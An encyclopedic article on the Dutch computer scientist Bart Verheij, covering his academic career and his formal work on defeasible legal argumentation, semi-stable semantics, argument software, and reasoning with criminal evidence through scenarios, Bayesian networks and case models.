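# Bart Verheij: career and work in artificial intelligence, argumentation and law

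## Career and posts from 1991 to 2026

Bart Verheij is a Dutch computer scientist who holds the chair of artificial intelligence and argumentation at the University of Groningen. He trained as a mathematician and did his doctorate partly in a law faculty. Most of his research since then concerns how to describe everyday, contestable reasoning, as opposed to mathematical proof, precisely enough for a computer to carry it out or check it. The University of Groningen describes his subject as the connections between knowledge, data and reasoning, which he approaches through argumentation, with law, evidence and mathematics as his inspiration. Argumentation here means giving reasons for a conclusion and contesting those reasons. Researchers in the field study which conclusions remain justified after all the reasons for and against them have been considered.

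Much of this work belongs to AI and law, a field whose researchers model legal reasoning by computer and also use law as a source of ideas for AI. One attraction of law is that legal rules have exceptions, which have exceptions themselves.

Under a simplified rule of contract law, whoever signs a contract must keep to it. Anna has signed a contract to buy a scooter, so she must pay. Then it turns out that she is sixteen, and a minor may withdraw from a contract. The seller answers that her parents gave permission beforehand, and that this makes a minor's contract binding. So she must pay after all.

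The first rule is *defeasible*, meaning that it is good enough to accept for now but new information can overturn it. The argument from Anna's age *attacks*, or counts against, the argument from the signature, and the argument from the parents' permission attacks the argument from age. The argument from the signature then becomes acceptable again, which researchers call *reinstatement*. The parents' permission only removes an objection and is not in itself a reason to pay anyone for a scooter. If the permission slip proves to be a forgery, Anna once again does not have to pay.

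None of this can happen in standard mathematical logic, where a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows however many more are added. Anyone who wants a formal theory of defeasible argument has to give up that guarantee and specify what replaces it.

### From algebraic geometry to a law faculty

Verheij received a master's degree in mathematics from the University of Amsterdam in 1991, according to *prof. dr. H.B. (Bart) Verheij*, a University of Groningen staff page with a dated list of his posts. He specialised in algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes that polynomial equations define. He then went to Maastricht for a doctorate across two faculties, split between the Department of Computer Science and the law faculty's Department of Metajuridica, which covered subjects that look at law from the outside, such as legal philosophy. He told Posthuma (2026), in *Organize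 AI in the same way as the law*, that the law faculty was a steep learning curve for "a hardcore mathematician" because the talk there was suddenly about society and how to organise it.

The computer scientist Jaap van den Herik supervised Verheij's doctorate, and the legal theorist Jaap Hage co-supervised it. Verheij was publishing with Hage and with Arno Lodder, another of Hage's doctoral students, as early as 1993. His dissertation, *Rules, Reasons, Arguments* (1996), is a set of formal studies of the kind of reasoning in the scooter example. Maastricht University awarded him the degree on 5 December 1996.

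The five-member assessment committee included John Pollock and Henry Prakken, who were both important to Verheij's later work. Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, had developed one of the early formal theories of defeasible reasoning. Verheij returned to Pollock's ideas in a 2014 conference paper, which took up Pollock's decision not to measure the strength of arguments by probabilities. Prakken, then at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, worked on legal argument and became one of Verheij's most frequent coauthors, with joint publications from 2006 onwards. The other members were Arie Hasman (chair), Jan Dietz of Delft and Frank van Dun.

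Verheij visited the computer science department of Washington University in St. Louis in 1996, and that of the Universidad Nacional del Sur in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, in 1999 and 2008. He became an assistant professor at Maastricht University in 2000. There he co-supervised Bram Roth's 2003 dissertation on reasoning by comparing legal cases.

### Groningen: the chair and the rank

Verheij moved to Groningen in 2004 as senior assistant professor and has worked there since, continuing his work on law. In 2005 he supervised several bachelor's projects that treated law as something that might emerge by itself in a simulated society. In one project, two students tried out property law on the Sugarscape, a well-known simulation in which simple agents gather sugar on a grid. He also co-supervised Floris Bex's 2009 dissertation on arguments and stories in criminal evidence, which began a long collaboration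 between them.

Outside his work on argument, Verheij worked with his Groningen colleague Rineke Verbrugge and the doctoral student Harmen de Weerd on "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others know and want. They built simulated agents that reason about each other's reasoning, and studied how much an agent benefits from knowing what another agent knows about it. Their papers include a 2013 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and a 2022 article on unpredictable negotiations.

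From 2012 to 2017 Verheij led a research project on forensic evidence with funding from NWO, the Dutch research council. During the project he spent the academic year 2013–2014 as resident fellow at CodeX, Stanford University's centre for legal informatics, which IAAIL's *Bart Verheij* (2018) describes as a collaboration between the Stanford AI Lab and Stanford Law School. While there he helped organise a 2014 symposium called *Trial With and Without Mathematics*. In the autumn of 2016 he was an invited researcher at the Isaac Newton Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cambridge, for its programme on probability and statistics in forensic science.

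Verheij has held a professorial chair since 2016 but has been a full professor only since 2022. The dates differ because a chair marks a field of research and teaching, while full professor is a rank. According to the University of Groningen's *Tenure track*, an assistant professor first becomes either an adjunct professor or an associate professor with *ius promovendi*, and only then a full professor. *Ius promovendi* is the right to act as the main supervisor of a doctorate, which Dutch universities long reserved for full professors. An adjunct professor may already use the title of professor, according to the University of Groningen's *Notitie tenure trackbeleid RUG 2024* (2024).

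These general rules come from versions later than Verheij's appointment, but his own dates fit them well. He became associate professor with the chair in 2016, senior associate professor in 2019 and full professor in 2022. He therefore spent six years in the middle rank, for which the University of Groningen (2020) set a maximum of seven. The list of dissertations in the University of Groningen's *PhD supervision* also fits. It lists him as "dr." and co-supervisor of De Weerd in 2015, and as "prof. dr." and full supervisor of Charlotte Vlek in 2016. His formal title between 2016 and 2022 may have been adjunct professor, though the staff page gives only "associate professor, professorial chair".

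Verheij gave his inaugural lecture, a public lecture customary for new Dutch professors, on 12 September 2017. The University of Groningen's announcement, *Inaugural lecture Mr Prof H.B. Verheij* (2017), already gave his title as professor. In the published text of the lecture, *Argumenten voor goede kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Arguments for good artificial intelligence", 2018), he proposed argumentation systems as a way to achieve AI with good answers, good reasons and good choices.

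From 2018 to 2024 Verheij headed the AI department and sat on the board of the Bernoulli Institute, which opened in November 2018 and houses Groningen's mathematics, computer science and AI. The department was hiring for much of this time. Around the turn of 2024 it advertised four posts at once, in subjects including machine learning, explainable AI and generative AI.

The largest research project of the period was Hybrid Intelligence, a ten-year programme of six Dutch universities that began in 2019. Amsterdam Data Science's *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched* describes its aim as combining human and machine intelligence, "expanding human intellect instead of replacing it". The government contributed about €20 million. Verheij co-coordinated the programme's line on responsible AI from 2019 to 2023.

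### Journals, societies and handbooks

Verheij is co-editor-in-chief of *Argument and Computation*, a journal about formal and computer models of argument, and section editor of *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. He held both positions by January 2018. *Argument and Computation* went open access in 2016, and in 2022 Verheij and Pietro Baroni wrote an editorial on how to keep that model inclusive and sustainable. Verheij has also co-edited special issues of *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, one in 2017 on AI for justice, with Bex, Prakken and Tom van Engers, and one in 2020 on evidence and decision making, with the philosopher Marcello Di Bello.

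The learned societies are small, and much of their work is running a conference. The October 2025 version of the University of Groningen's *prof. dr. H.B. (Bart) Verheij* lists the dates of his roles in four of them.

IAAIL, the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law, runs the field's main international conference, ICAIL. As programme chair of the 2013 conference in Rome, Verheij led the selection of papers. He was later the association's vice-president, and its president in 2018 and 2019. In his presidential address at the conference in Montreal on 19 June 2019, he argued that AI should take law as its model. The address appeared the next year as *Artificial intelligence as law* (Verheij, 2020).

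Verheij was vice-president and secretary of JURIX, the Foundation for Legal Knowledge Based Systems, from 2016 to 2024. The foundation holds a conference every December, and he helped bring the 31st to Groningen in 2018.

COMMA is a conference series on computational models of argument. Verheij was programme chair of the 2012 conference in Vienna and president of the steering committee from 2021 to 2024.

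The fourth body, BNVKI, is the association for AI in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Verheij sat on its board from 2016 to 2023 as "community builder". His work in that role included organising sessions with colleagues at the association's yearly conference, where university staff from across the region presented their research, and co-chairing the 2017 conference in Groningen.

For a few years he ran a department while helping to run several societies. In 2024 he left the headship, the institute's board, JURIX and the COMMA presidency, but kept his roles at the two journals.

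He has also written parts of the reference works that introduce newcomers to the field. The *Handbook of Argumentation Theory* (2014), which he wrote with Frans van Eemeren and four other argumentation scholars, covers a discipline that developed mainly in philosophy and the study of communication. Its chapter on argumentation and artificial intelligence introduces AI to people who study argument. He published two more handbook chapters in 2018, one with Van Eemeren on formal and computational argumentation theory and one with Di Bello on reasoning with evidence. "Computational Models of Legal Argument" (2024), written with Trevor Bench-Capon, Katie Atkinson, Bex and Prakken for the third volume of the *Handbook of Formal Argumentation*, surveys what formal models have contributed to law, for readers who already know such models well.

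### Position in late 2026

As of September 2026, Verheij was a full professor in the Bernoulli Institute and a member of its Multi-Agent Systems group, and he held three other roles. He was no longer head of the AI department, though some web pages still list him as such, including his Girona Evidence Week speaker biography, *Verheij, Bart*.

Verheij has been a scholar of the Jantina Tammes School, Groningen's interdisciplinary school for digital society, technology and AI, since 1 January 2025. The University of Groningen's *First JTS Scholars announced at JTS Year-End Event* lists him among the first ten. According to the university's *JTS Scholar Programme*, scholars serve a three-year term, which can be extended, and spend about half a day a month on the role. They are expected to take part in at least one joint activity a year. Verheij described the job to Posthuma as getting disciplines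 and faculties to work together.

He is also the figurehead of the science faculty's Digital Challenge. The title suggests a public role more than a managerial one, and Corporaal (2025) presents him that way. In *AI Factory in Groningen advances digital sovereignty*, he is the faculty's "digitization figurehead" and explains the plans for a European-backed AI centre and supercomputer in the city. In 2026 he joined the executive board of Hybrid Intelligence, which runs until 2029.

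In January 2018 IAAIL credited Verheij with more than a hundred peer-reviewed publications and an h-index above 25, meaning that more than 25 of his publications had each been cited more than 25 times. By 2026 he had over 150 publications and an h-index over 40. Ten doctoral candidates he supervised or co-supervised had finished by the end of 2024, most recently Heng Zheng and Cor Steging, both that year. His more recent doctoral projects extend well beyond law. Two that began in September 2024 belong to CogniGron, a Groningen programme that combines AI and materials research. Another, with the journalism researchers Joëlle Swart and Marcel Broersma, is about how people judge the reliability of news now that machines can write it.

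## Formal models of rules, reasons and arguments

In the dispute over Anna's scooter, the answer depended on which arguments had come up so far. Verheij opens his dissertation with a similar, non-legal case. On his way to work, John sees that the ice on the lake is thick enough for skating. His colleague Mary is absent, and Harry says that she always takes time off to skate when the ice is thick enough. John concludes that Mary has gone skating and that he will not be able to finish his own work. Then Mary's boss tells him that she forbade Mary to take the day off and that Mary is in a meeting.

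Classical logic never withdraws a conclusion, so the news would leave John with a contradiction, from which anything follows. He could escape it only by declaring one of his premises false. Most people would instead keep Harry's remark as a rule about Mary and treat the ban as an exception. Lawyers do the same with statutes, whose drafters cannot foresee every case.

Verheij built two formal systems for this kind of reasoning. Reason-Based Logic is about what rules and reasons are, and CumulA is about how an argument's standing changes while people argue. He quoted a complaint by Frans van Eemeren, later his coauthor, and colleagues that formal logic takes a lot of effort to study and that "the return on the effort spent is slight". Verheij conceded that nonmonotonic logics, in which new premises can cancel old conclusions, had given grounds for this complaint. To address it, he put an informal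 example before every formal definition.

### Reason-Based Logic

Jaap Hage started Reason-Based Logic and developed it further with Verheij. Standard logic usually writes a rule as an if–then sentence, which is true or false and has no other features. Hage and Verheij treated a rule as an object with a condition and a conclusion, so that one can state facts about it, as one can about a person or a house. This is the first proposition that Verheij (1996), in *Stellingen*, the list of theses accompanying his dissertation, undertook to defend. Four of these facts matter most:

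- A rule is *valid* if some community generally accepts arguments that rely on it. Legal validity is something else, and depends on how a legislature made the rule.
- A rule is *excluded* in a particular case if there is a reason why it does not cover that case.
- A rule is *applicable* if it is valid, its condition holds and it is not excluded.
- A rule *applies* if the reasoner actually uses it, which produces a reason for its conclusion.

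Verheij regards applying a rule as an act, and there can be reasons against performing an act, so a rule can be applicable and still not apply.

In one of his examples, John has robbed Peter, and there is a valid rule that robbers should be punished.

1. The condition of the rule holds and nothing excludes it, so the rule is applicable.
2. The robbery is therefore a reason to apply the rule. There is no reason against applying it, so it applies.
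3. The robbery is now a reason for punishing John. With no reason on the other side, the conclusion would follow, because any reason outweighs none.
4. However, John is a minor and a first offender, and another valid rule holds that minor first offenders should not be punished. By the same steps, this rule yields a reason against punishing him.
5. The two reasons now have to be weighed. The logic contains no weights, so neither conclusion follows until someone adds a statement that one reason outweighs the other. Verheij adds that John's youth and clean record outweigh the robbery, and John goes unpunished.

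Suppose John also injured Peter. There are now two reasons for punishment, so the earlier comparison no longer settles the matter. John's youth has to be weighed against both reasons together, and they may jointly outweigh it even if neither does alone. The philosopher John Pollock called this the accrual of reasons. He thought it a natural supposition but rejected it, which surprised Verheij.

A rule can also fail before the reasons for and against its conclusion are weighed. A Dutch rule that drunk drivers should be fined is excluded if the driver was in Germany. A ban on sleeping in a railway station, meant to keep tramps from spending the night there, is applicable to an old lady who dozes off while waiting for a late train, but applying it to her would defeat its purpose. If this reason against applying the ban outweighs the reason for applying it, the ban yields no reason against her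 nap.

Step 1 poses a technical difficulty, because a rule is applicable unless it follows that something excludes it, but what follows is only known once the reasoning is complete. Verheij adapted a solution from Raymond Reiter's 1980 default logic. One guesses the complete set of conclusions in advance, then derives whatever follows from the premises, treating a rule as excluded only if the guess contains its exclusion. If the derivation produces exactly the guessed set, that set is an *extension*. The drunk-driving rule and a drunk driver together have one extension. Two rules that exclude each other have two extensions, and in each a different rule excludes the other. Some sets of premises have none, and Verheij left it to whoever writes down the rules to avoid such paradoxes.

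Writing down the rules is a lot of work. In the drunk-driving example, which has no opposing argument, Verheij needs nine formal sentences, including the two premises, to derive the fine. For real law, someone would have to enter every rule, exception and comparison of reasons by hand. Verheij acknowledged that having to specify when rules conflict can be seen as "a heavy burden", though he thought it could also make conflicts more manageable. He also accepted that nobody can list all the exceptions to a legal rule in advance. He handles unforeseen exceptions with reasons against applying the rule, as in the old lady's case, but somebody still has to notice those exceptions.

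In *Results and conclusions*, the closing chapter of his dissertation, Verheij expected legal practice to force "several adjustments and compromises" and announced a project to test the ideas on tort law, the law of wrongful damage. According to *Research*, his own overview of his work, he modelled part of Dutch tort law with Hage and Arno Lodder in 1997, then made a second, improved attempt with Hage and Gerrit van Maanen.

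### Rules and principles

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a sharp distinction between rules and principles, which he called a logical one. A rule, such as "a will is invalid unless signed by three witnesses", applies in an all-or-nothing way, while a principle, such as "no man may profit from his own wrong", has a weight that a judge balances against other principles. Verheij argued that these differences do not require a strict logical distinction.

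His main example is an article of the Dutch Civil Code under which the sale of a house does not end an existing rental contract. The principle that people should be protected against threats to the enjoyment of their home favours the tenant, while the principle that contracts bind only the parties to them favours the buyer, who did not sign the rental contract. The legislature has already weighed these principles, so a judge who applies the article should not weigh them again.

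Verheij represents the article and both principles as the same kind of object, and adds a general rule that excludes a rule's underlying principles whenever that rule applies. Nothing then competes with the article, so its conclusion follows directly, and the reasoning looks all-or-nothing. Typical principles exclude nothing, typical rules exclude everything that might interfere with them, and many rules fall in between, excluding only some of their competitors.

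This is enough for the claim in *Stellingen*, since a single formalism that reproduces both behaviours shows that two are not needed. It does not show that lawyers could do without Dworkin's distinction, because they would still have to say which rules exclude which principles, and that information preserves much of the distinction. Henry Prakken also found a problem that arises when a consideration the legislature never weighed bears on the sale. The article still excludes the principle that protects tenants, so nobody can weigh that principle together with the new consideration. Verheij agreed that this was not always desirable and left it for further study.

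Reason-Based Logic also accounts for analogy. If the owner gives the house away instead of selling it, the article does not cover the case and no longer excludes the two principles behind it. A judge can then weigh those principles afresh, rely on a similar rule about gifts that rests on the same principles, or cite a principle as a reason to apply the article even though its condition does not hold. The last option is possible only because Reason-Based Logic separates applying a rule from its being applicable.

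### CumulA

CumulA takes the rules as given and follows the arguments as people put them forward. A *stage* consists of the arguments that people have taken into account so far, each marked as defeated or undefeated. Hage, who was sceptical of the idea at first, teasingly called the stages *wolkjes* ("little clouds"), which led to cumulus clouds and then to the name CumulA.

The three arguments about the scooter can come up in six different orders. In all six, the arguments from the signature and the parents' permission end up undefeated, and the argument from age ends up defeated. But Anna's obligation disappears and returns only if the signature comes first, then the age and then the permission. Verheij drew diagrams of all the possible orders, in which reinstatement is one path among several.

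The status of an argument also depends on its structure. If an early step fails, everything built on it fails too. Some arguments fail even though each step is acceptable on its own. For example, a heap of sand minus one grain is still a heap, but the argument fails if this step is repeated until no sand is left. Adding an independent reason for a conclusion never makes an argument worse and may prevent its defeat, as when John's robbery and the injury together defeat the plea for leniency.

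CumulA can also express conflicts within a group of arguments. For example, if an employer has two jobs and three qualified candidates, there is an argument "qualified, so hired" for each candidate. Verheij could represent this conflict as the defeat of all three arguments together, or as a free choice in which any two of them defeat the third. According to *Results and conclusions*, no earlier formalism had combined all these types of defeat. The same chapter notes that CumulA had no rich language for rules, that Reason-Based Logic had no account of the process of arguing, and that nobody had yet turned CumulA into a program.

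### Arguments in a circle

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a much sparser theory, which became the standard one. An *argumentation framework* is a set of arguments together with a relation that records which argument attacks which. What the arguments are about, and how they are built, does not matter. The question is then which sets of arguments a reasonable person could accept together, and Dung gave several answers:

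- A set is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks another argument in it, or itself.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and strikes back at every attacker: whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not part of a larger admissible set.
- A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

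A stable extension determines whether each argument is accepted or rejected, but some frameworks have no stable extension. In *Two Approaches to Dialectical Argumentation* (1996), Verheij simplified the stages of CumulA to fit Dung's setting and defined two alternatives. Both use the *range* of a set, which is the set itself plus everything it attacks. A *stage extension* is a conflict-free set whose range is not strictly contained in the range of any other conflict-free set. An *admissible stage extension* is defined the same way, with admissible sets in place of conflict-free sets.

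For an example, take three witnesses. A's testimony is that B is a liar, B's is that C is a liar, and C's is that A is a liar, so A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A. There is also a document D, which attacks nothing and which nobody disputes. Any two of the witnesses are in conflict, so a conflict-free set contains at most one of them. These are the conflict-free sets that include D:

| Accepted | Attacked by the accepted set | No verdict | Admissible? |
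|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | B | C | no |
| B, D | C | A | no |
| C, D | A | B | no |
| D | none | A, B, C | yes |

A stable extension would have to include D, since nothing attacks it, and leave the third column empty. No row meets both conditions, so there is no stable extension. The conflict among the witnesses therefore prevents the stable semantics from giving a result for an unrelated document.

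The first three rows are the stage extensions. Each has a range of three arguments, and no conflict-free set covers all four. None of the three is admissible. For instance, C attacks A, and only B attacks C, but we cannot accept B along with A. The only admissible sets are the empty set and the set containing only D, so the last row is the single admissible stage extension. Both proposals therefore still let us accept the document, but each stage extension also includes one of the three witnesses, whereas the admissible stage extension includes none.

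Verheij justifies believing A, even though C's accusation stands unanswered, by appealing to the process of arguing. At a given stage, an argument only needs a defence against the attackers that people have taken into account, so someone who has heard A and B but not C has good reason to believe A. Martin Caminada adds in *An Algorithm for Stage Semantics* that stage extensions treat odd and even circles alike. If just two witnesses accuse each other, even the stable extensions offer a choice between them, and it is not obvious why a third witness should remove that choice. For a court, which has usually heard everyone, the more cautious answer seems better.

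Caminada arrived at admissible stage extensions independently in 2006 and named them semi-stable. In *Semi-Stable Semantics*, he proved the two definitions equivalent and credited Verheij with the notion of range. Caminada thought the 1996 work had received less attention than it arguably deserved, because few people had taken up the stages approach and the paper had appeared at a small local conference. He also showed why the idea is attractive. Every stable extension is semi-stable, and if a framework has any stable extensions, they are its only semi-stable ones. Every finite framework has at least one semi-stable extension, and arguments unconnected to a given argument cannot affect its status.

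Infinite frameworks may have no stage or semi-stable extension. Verheij gave an infinite series of arguments, each attacking all the earlier ones, that has no stage extension because whichever argument one accepts, a later one has a larger range. He later constructed a more involved framework with no semi-stable extension in *A note on the semi-stable semantics of abstract argumentation systems* (Verheij, 2009). In *On the Existence of Semi-Stable Extensions*, Caminada and Verheij presented as an open problem the exact conditions under which a semi-stable extension exists.

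### DefLog and Toulmin's scheme

Dung's frameworks contain attacks but no support, and they provide no way to argue about whether an attack is a good one. Verheij's next system, DefLog, allows both. He set it out in a 2003 article after using it in earlier papers. Its language adds to plain statements a conditional, "if P, then Q", and an operator, "it is defeated that P". The statement "if R, then it is defeated that C" then expresses that R attacks C, and one can support or attack it like any other statement. Bram Roth, whose dissertation Verheij co-supervised, called this *entanglement*.

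The user gives DefLog a set of assumptions, all open to defeat, which it tries to divide into justified and defeated ones. The justified assumptions must not both support and attack the same statement, and they must attack every defeated assumption. Such a division closely resembles a stable extension and has the same weakness, since some sets of assumptions allow several divisions and others, such as three assumptions that attack each other in a circle, allow none.

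*Evaluating arguments based on Toulmin's scheme* (Verheij, 2001) applies DefLog to the argument scheme of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, a famous critic of formal logic. Toulmin had argued in 1958 that premises and conclusions are too crude a format for real arguments. His example starts from a *datum*, that Harry was born in Bermuda, and ends in a *claim*, that Harry is a British subject. A *warrant* licenses the step: people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. Statutes provide the *backing* for the warrant. The claim carries a *qualifier*, "presumably", and is open to *rebuttal*, for instance if Harry has become an American citizen.

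In DefLog, the step from datum to claim is a conditional, "if Harry was born in Bermuda, he is a British subject", and the warrant is a reason for that conditional. Verheij could then separate five things that a rebuttal might attack:

- the datum (Harry was born in London);
- the claim (Harry has become an American);
- the warrant (people born in Bermuda are normally French);
- the conditional that links datum to claim;
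- the link between the warrant and that conditional, which fails if the warrant does not cover Harry, perhaps because both his parents were foreigners.

Toulmin had mentioned three of these without distinguishing them. He had also never explained how a rebuttal changes the evaluation of an argument, which Verheij considered a major omission.

DefLog does evaluate the argument. Suppose we assume the datum, the conditional from the datum to the claim, that Harry is an American citizen, and that his citizenship defeats the conditional. The only possible division of these assumptions has the conditional defeated and the other three justified. The claim that Harry is British is then neither justified nor defeated, because his birthplace no longer supports it and nothing in the assumptions shows that it is false.

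Verheij concluded that most of Toulmin's scheme stays close to standard logic and only the rebuttal requires a real departure from it. This is a smaller break with logic than Toulmin thought he was making. Verheij acknowledged that he had to adapt some of Toulmin's ideas. The qualifier loses the most, because it becomes part of the claim and the difference between "presumably" and "certainly" has no formal meaning in DefLog.

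### Programs for drawing arguments

Verheij also built two programs, Argue! and ArguMed, which he called argument assistants. The version of ArguMed based on DefLog works out which statements are justified and displays the result as a diagram. Verheij's diagrams of Harry's case illustrate the notation. An exclamation mark stands for an assumption and a question mark for a statement at issue. Arrows show support, and arrows that end in a cross show attack. An arrow can point at another arrow, so the warrant points at the arrow from datum to claim. Justified statements appear in dark bold type. If Harry's American citizenship is changed from an assumption to a statement at issue, the claim that he is British becomes justified.

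His book *Virtual Arguments* (2005) covers the design of these programs and the logic behind them. The subtitle describes them as assistants "for Lawyers and Other Arguers", though it was unclear whether lawyers would want them. *Research* records a qualitative user evaluation of ArguMed that followed a fixed protocol. Such a test can show where users get stuck, but not whether the program helps them argue better.

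Verheij later developed ArguGuide with Maaike Schweers, Stijn Colen and Fokie Cnossen. The team had people solve a legal case and found that the ArguGuide design improved their performance by a statistically significant amount. They reported this very briefly at the 2009 ICAIL conference. The result is encouraging, but a statistically significant improvement can be small, and solving a set case differs from running a law practice. It is also weak evidence for argument diagrams, because ArguGuide focused more on the content of arguments than on drawing them. *Research* calls ArguGuide a "deviant strand" of argumentation software. Verheij had already written a paper in 2007 on how to make argumentation software more useful to professionals.

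He also helped develop teaching material to improve Dutch law students' argumentative skills, and it reached its fourth printing in 2011. In *Research* he describes this work as "very sobering, hence fruitful" for someone trying to make formal models of argument natural.

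## Reasoning with criminal evidence: arguments, scenarios and probabilities

The dispute in the scooter example was about which rules applied to Anna, since everyone agreed that she had signed the contract. In a criminal trial, the facts themselves are often in dispute. A judge has to infer what somebody did from evidence such as a witness statement, a DNA match or a phone record, none of which guarantees the conclusion. In *Proof with and without probabilities*, Verheij (2017) cites Ton Derksen's estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of criminal convictions in the Netherlands are mistaken.

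Researchers mainly use arguments, scenarios and probabilities to check reasoning with criminal evidence. Verheij's interest in combining them began in Maastricht, where he wrote a text in 2000 on how arguments and stories are connected. He was still addressing the subject in September 2025, when he gave the keynote *Hybrid Reasoning with Evidence* in Hagen.

### What each method captures and misses

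An argument analysis traces every step from the evidence to the conclusion. For example, it might conclude that the suspect was at the house because a neighbour says she saw the suspect there and neighbours can usually recognise each other. Each step relies on a generalisation, and writing the steps out shows where an exception might apply. But according to Prakken, Bex and Mackor (2020), in *Editors' Review and Introduction*, this method gives no overview of a mass of evidence, because it does not compare whole accounts of the crime. It also has no systematic way to express degrees of uncertainty.

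A scenario is a coherent story about what may have happened. In a scenario analysis, the judge asks which of several scenarios best explains the evidence. Psychological research suggests that people handle a lot of evidence more easily this way, but a good story can convince people without being true. Willem Wagenaar, Peter van Koppen and Hans Crombag tried to limit this risk with their theory of "anchored narratives", which requires a story to rest on critically examined common-sense generalisations. Even so, the method does not specify how much weight a piece of evidence deserves.

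Probability theory does specify this, through Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds of guilt = likelihood ratio × prior odds of guilt

The prior odds are the odds of guilt before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the suspect is guilty, divided by its probability if the suspect is innocent. Fenton, Neil and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks*, give the example of a DNA trace on an island with 10,000 possible sources. The test always matches the true source and matches anyone else one time in 1,000, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. But the probability that a matching suspect left the trace is about 9 per cent, because around ten other islanders would match.

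Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence is correct only if the pieces are independent. A *Bayesian network* can also handle dependent evidence. It is a graph in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The tables are hard to fill in because nobody has the data for most events in a criminal case.

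### Stories supported by arguments

Floris Bex's doctoral research (2005–2009), part of a project with Verheij, Henry Prakken and Van Koppen, combined the first two methods. In their hybrid theory, a story explains the main observations in a case, and arguments from the evidence support or attack parts of the story. In a burglary case, a neighbour's testimony might support the part where the suspect enters the garden. If it was too dark for her to see his face, that weakens this support without contradicting the story. The theory also helps identify parts of the story that have no supporting evidence. *Arguments, Stories and Evidence* adds Bex and Verheij's list of critical questions, which point to typical sources of doubt.

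Van Koppen brought the psychology of anchored narratives to the collaboration, and Prakken had published a formal model of arguments about evidence with Bex and others in 2003. Verheij had shown in 2000 that the anchored narratives theory relied on ideas from argumentation. Bex combined the two approaches in his dissertation, *Evidence for a Good Story*, which earned him the distinction *cum laude*. Prakken and Van Koppen were his main supervisors and Verheij was his co-supervisor. All four published a formal version of the combined theory in 2010. Bex is now a professor at Utrecht and Tilburg and scientific director of the Dutch police's AI lab, according to Girona Evidence Week's *Floris Bex*.

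### Scenarios and arguments in Bayesian networks

The hybrid theory still had no systematic account of uncertainty. The forensic science project that Verheij led from 2012 to 2017 therefore brought in probabilities, using Bayesian networks. *Research* lists four main results, two from Charlotte Vlek in Groningen and two from Sjoerd Timmer in Utrecht:

- Vlek developed a method for building a network by hand from competing scenarios and the evidence (2014). She tried it on the Anjum murders, a Dutch case with complex evidence.
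- She then developed a method for generating a text that explains such a network in terms of its scenarios (2016). Her case study was a murder case with DNA evidence that had ended in an acquittal.
- Timmer found a way to put argument schemes into a network (2015). An argument scheme is a common pattern of argument, such as relying on a witness, together with critical questions, such as whether the witness is sincere.
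- He also developed an algorithm that extracts arguments from a finished network (2017), so that a judge or prosecutor can follow the reasoning without reading probability tables.

Verheij concluded that Bayesian networks can represent both arguments and scenarios, but the project ran into two familiar problems. A network requires more numbers than anyone can reasonably supply, and people easily misread its arrows as causal when they may show only that two variables are related. Explanatory text and extracted arguments help with the misreading but don't supply the missing numbers.

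### Case models

Verheij's own answer was a formalism that works without numbers but agrees with probability theory. He sketched the idea in *To catch a thief with and without numbers* (2014) and first published the formalism in *Correct Grounded Reasoning with Presumptive Arguments*, a 2016 conference paper. A *case model* is a set of cases, each of which is a logical sentence describing a possible combination of events and evidence. It has to meet these conditions:

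- Each case is free of contradictions.
- No two cases can be true together, and no case appears twice in different words.
- A preference order ranks all the cases, with ties allowed. If one case ranks at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, then the first ranks at least as high as the third.

An argument leads from premises to a conclusion, and the model provides three tests for arguments. In these tests, a case "contains" a statement if the statement follows logically from the case.

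- The argument is *coherent* if at least one case contains both the premises and the conclusion.
- It is *presumptively valid* if, among the cases that contain the premises, a highest-ranked one also contains the conclusion.
- It is *conclusive* if it is coherent and every case that contains the premises also contains the conclusion.

Verheij uses the presumption of innocence as an example. The simplest version has two cases. In one, the suspect is innocent. In the other, the suspect is guilty and there is evidence of it. The innocent case ranks higher, so innocence is presumptively valid when there are no premises. Once there is evidence, only the guilty case fits, so guilt is conclusive and innocence is no longer coherent.

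That version leaves no room for weak evidence. A second version has a witness and a DNA match, and four cases in order of preference:

| Case | Suspect | Witness | DNA match | Example probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | innocent | no | not specified | 40% |
| 2 | guilty | yes | no | 30% |
| 3 | innocent | yes | no | 20% |
| 4 | guilty | yes | yes | 10% |

At the start all four cases are open and case 1 ranks highest, so we presume innocence. When the witness comes forward, case 1 drops out and case 2 ranks highest. Guilt is now presumptively valid, but case 3 keeps innocence possible. The DNA match then removes cases 2 and 3, leaving only case 4. Guilt is now conclusive, even though case 4 ranked lowest at the start.

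The last column shows one of many ways to assign numbers that fit the order. Verheij proved that the orders allowed in a case model are exactly those that some assignment of positive probabilities can produce. An argument is then coherent if its premises and conclusion have a positive probability of being true together, and conclusive if its conclusion has probability 1 given its premises. With the numbers in the table, the probability of guilt rises from 40 per cent to 67 per cent after the witness's testimony and to 100 per cent after the DNA match.

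Presumptive validity depends on the most probable single case, which can give odd results. Suppose one case of innocence has a probability of 40 per cent, and three cases of guilt, each with a different motive, have 20 per cent each. Innocence is presumptively valid, although guilt is more probable overall. Merging the three cases of guilt into one would reverse the presumption, so the result depends on how finely the modeller divides the possibilities.

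In a case model, the cases determine which arguments attack which, whereas in Dung's frameworks someone has to specify the attacks. A new fact defeats a presumptively valid argument if adding it to the premises makes the argument no longer presumptively valid. For example, suppose a witness places the suspect at the crime scene, and the case in which the witness is right ranks above the case in which the witness is mistaken. If the witness turns out to be mistaken, only the lower-ranked case remains, and it leaves open where the suspect was. The testimony no longer supports the conclusion that the suspect was there, but nothing supports the opposite conclusion either. Pollock called this undercutting, as opposed to rebutting, where the new fact supports the opposite conclusion.

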